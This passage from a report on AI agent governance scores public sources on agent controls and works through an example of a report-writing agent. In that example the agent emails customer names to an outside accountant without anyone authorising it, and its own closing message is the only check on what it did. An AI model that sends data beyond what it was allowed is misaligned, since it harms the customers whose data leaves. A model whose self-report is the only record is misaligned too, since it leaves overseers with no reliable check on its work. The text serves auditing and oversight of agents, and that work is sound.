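Three rows add up to 62 because the stage did not apply to one source. Under the fairly strict standard, retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and asking the same model again did not automatically count as independent validation. Many sources mentioned human review or rollback without explaining when review happened or which effects could be reversed. The only clear case of contestation came from general work on AI design, not from a description of an agent.

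Part of this imbalance is unsurprising, since a research paper about a coding agent has little reason to describe a complaints procedure. But the pattern was the same in the 17 other documents, where 11 clearly described the agent's tools, one clearly described a checkpoint, and none clearly described recovery. One person did the main coding of the documents, and the study gives no measure of whether a second person would have agreed. The sample also favoured technically detailed sources. The counts describe what the public can learn about agents, so they can't show how many agents in use lack these controls.

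The next table applies the test to the report agent's email. The first version of the agent runs from the manager's own account without an approval gate. The second has the narrower permissions, complete log, approval gate and ten-minute outbox from earlier sections. In the second version, a colleague with access to customer names has added the largest lost customer to the report by hand.

| Stage | First version | Improved version |
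|---|---|---|
| Permission | Broken: nobody authorised sending customer names to the accountant | Holds: the manager keeps the recipient list |
| Action | Holds: the mail server recorded the email | Holds |
| Trace | Weak: the log mixes the agent's actions with the manager's | Holds: the log links the request, file, rule and approval |
| Checkpoint | Broken: the email left at once | Holds: the email waits until someone has read the report |
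| Validation | Broken: the only check was the agent's own closing message | Weak: a person checks the file but may miss something |
| Recovery | Broken: nobody can recall the email | Weak: the company can cancel it for ten minutes |
| Contestation | Broken: customers don't know what happened | Broken: the named customer still has no notice and no way to identify the email |

In the first version, the chain breaks at the first stage. The manager asked for a report, but nobody decided who should receive it, and the agent emailed it because it was technically able to. A better log would have recorded this failure but not prevented it.

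The improved version still fails the customer, who never used the agent and can't see its log. The company could repair this last stage cheaply by giving every external email a reference number, naming a person to handle complaints, telling customers when it shares their names, and keeping the record long enough for them to respond.

The test finds missing links but doesn't measure how well the existing ones work. For example, the checkpoint passes because a person can reject the email, even though reviewers often approve unsafe requests, as described earlier.

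### Controls that exist only on paper

*When Agents Act Unwatched* distinguishes between a control that a company has documented, one that somebody has observed during an action, and one that changed the outcome. For the report agent, a written policy that requires approval for external email is evidence only that the control is documented. A log showing that the program paused before sending is evidence that the control was observed during an action. Evidence that the control changed the outcome has to show that it stopped a bad email.

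PocketOS's safety rules, OpenAI's monitoring in July and OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September all failed to meet the last standard. Someone reading either organisation's documents beforehand could have concluded that its controls were in place.

A company can test its approval gate by planting emails that break the rules, using dummy data and a mail server that delivers nothing. If reviewers refuse all 20 planted emails, they could still be missing up to 14% of such emails, at the 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 5%, they would have to refuse 59 planted emails without a miss. The company should repeat the test when the model, the tools or the reviewers change.

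Some harm occurs even when every control works. If the manager puts the wrong accounting firm on the approved list, the agent will follow its permissions and the log will show no violations. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* likewise argues that harmful results in public agencies often come from choices about a system's goals and data. An evaluator therefore has to examine the decisions behind a control as well as whether it works.

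For an agent like this one, an outside evaluator would need at least:

- the permissions and rules in force at the time, with the names of those who approved them;
- complete logs from the agent and the systems it touched, stored where the agent could not alter them;
- the exact screens that reviewers saw, and their decisions;
- a test copy in which the evaluator can attempt forbidden actions;
- the staff and records behind any decision to continue after a warning.

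Access to the model alone would provide almost none of this. The last item matters because people can get used to warnings. Singh compares OpenAI's July restart with the Challenger space shuttle disaster. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, repeated judgments that the shuttle's technical problems were manageable made further problems easier to accept. Singh also wants evaluators to have enough time to verify the evidence, and wants their access protected when their findings are unwelcome.

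Governments disagree with some researchers about whether to make such access compulsory. Teo told Singapore's parliament that a rigid requirement for AI developers to open their models could lead them to share less. Passi and Singh argue that access should not depend on a supplier's goodwill after something has gone wrong, and advise deployers to require logs and independent assessment as conditions of adoption. A supplier is least certain to cooperate after an incident that embarrasses it, so a deployer is safer with a right of access agreed in advance. That right can be limited to what an investigation needs. For example, an evaluator can usually trace how customer names left the company without seeing every name.

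### Observable signs

Signs that an agent is governed:

- Staff can name the person responsible for the agent, and that person has the authority to stop it.
- An email to an unlisted address fails in a test, even when the agent tries to send it.
- An auditor can choose any external email and find the request, permission and approval behind it.
- The company knows how many planted errors its reviewers missed.
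- An outsider can challenge an action and reach someone with access to the log.

Signs that it is not:

- The only evidence of a rule is a prompt or a policy document.
- The agent works under an employee's account.
- Reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds, and nobody has tested them.
- Staff rely on the agent's own summary to find out what it did.
- The agent's permissions have grown since deployment, and nobody can explain why.
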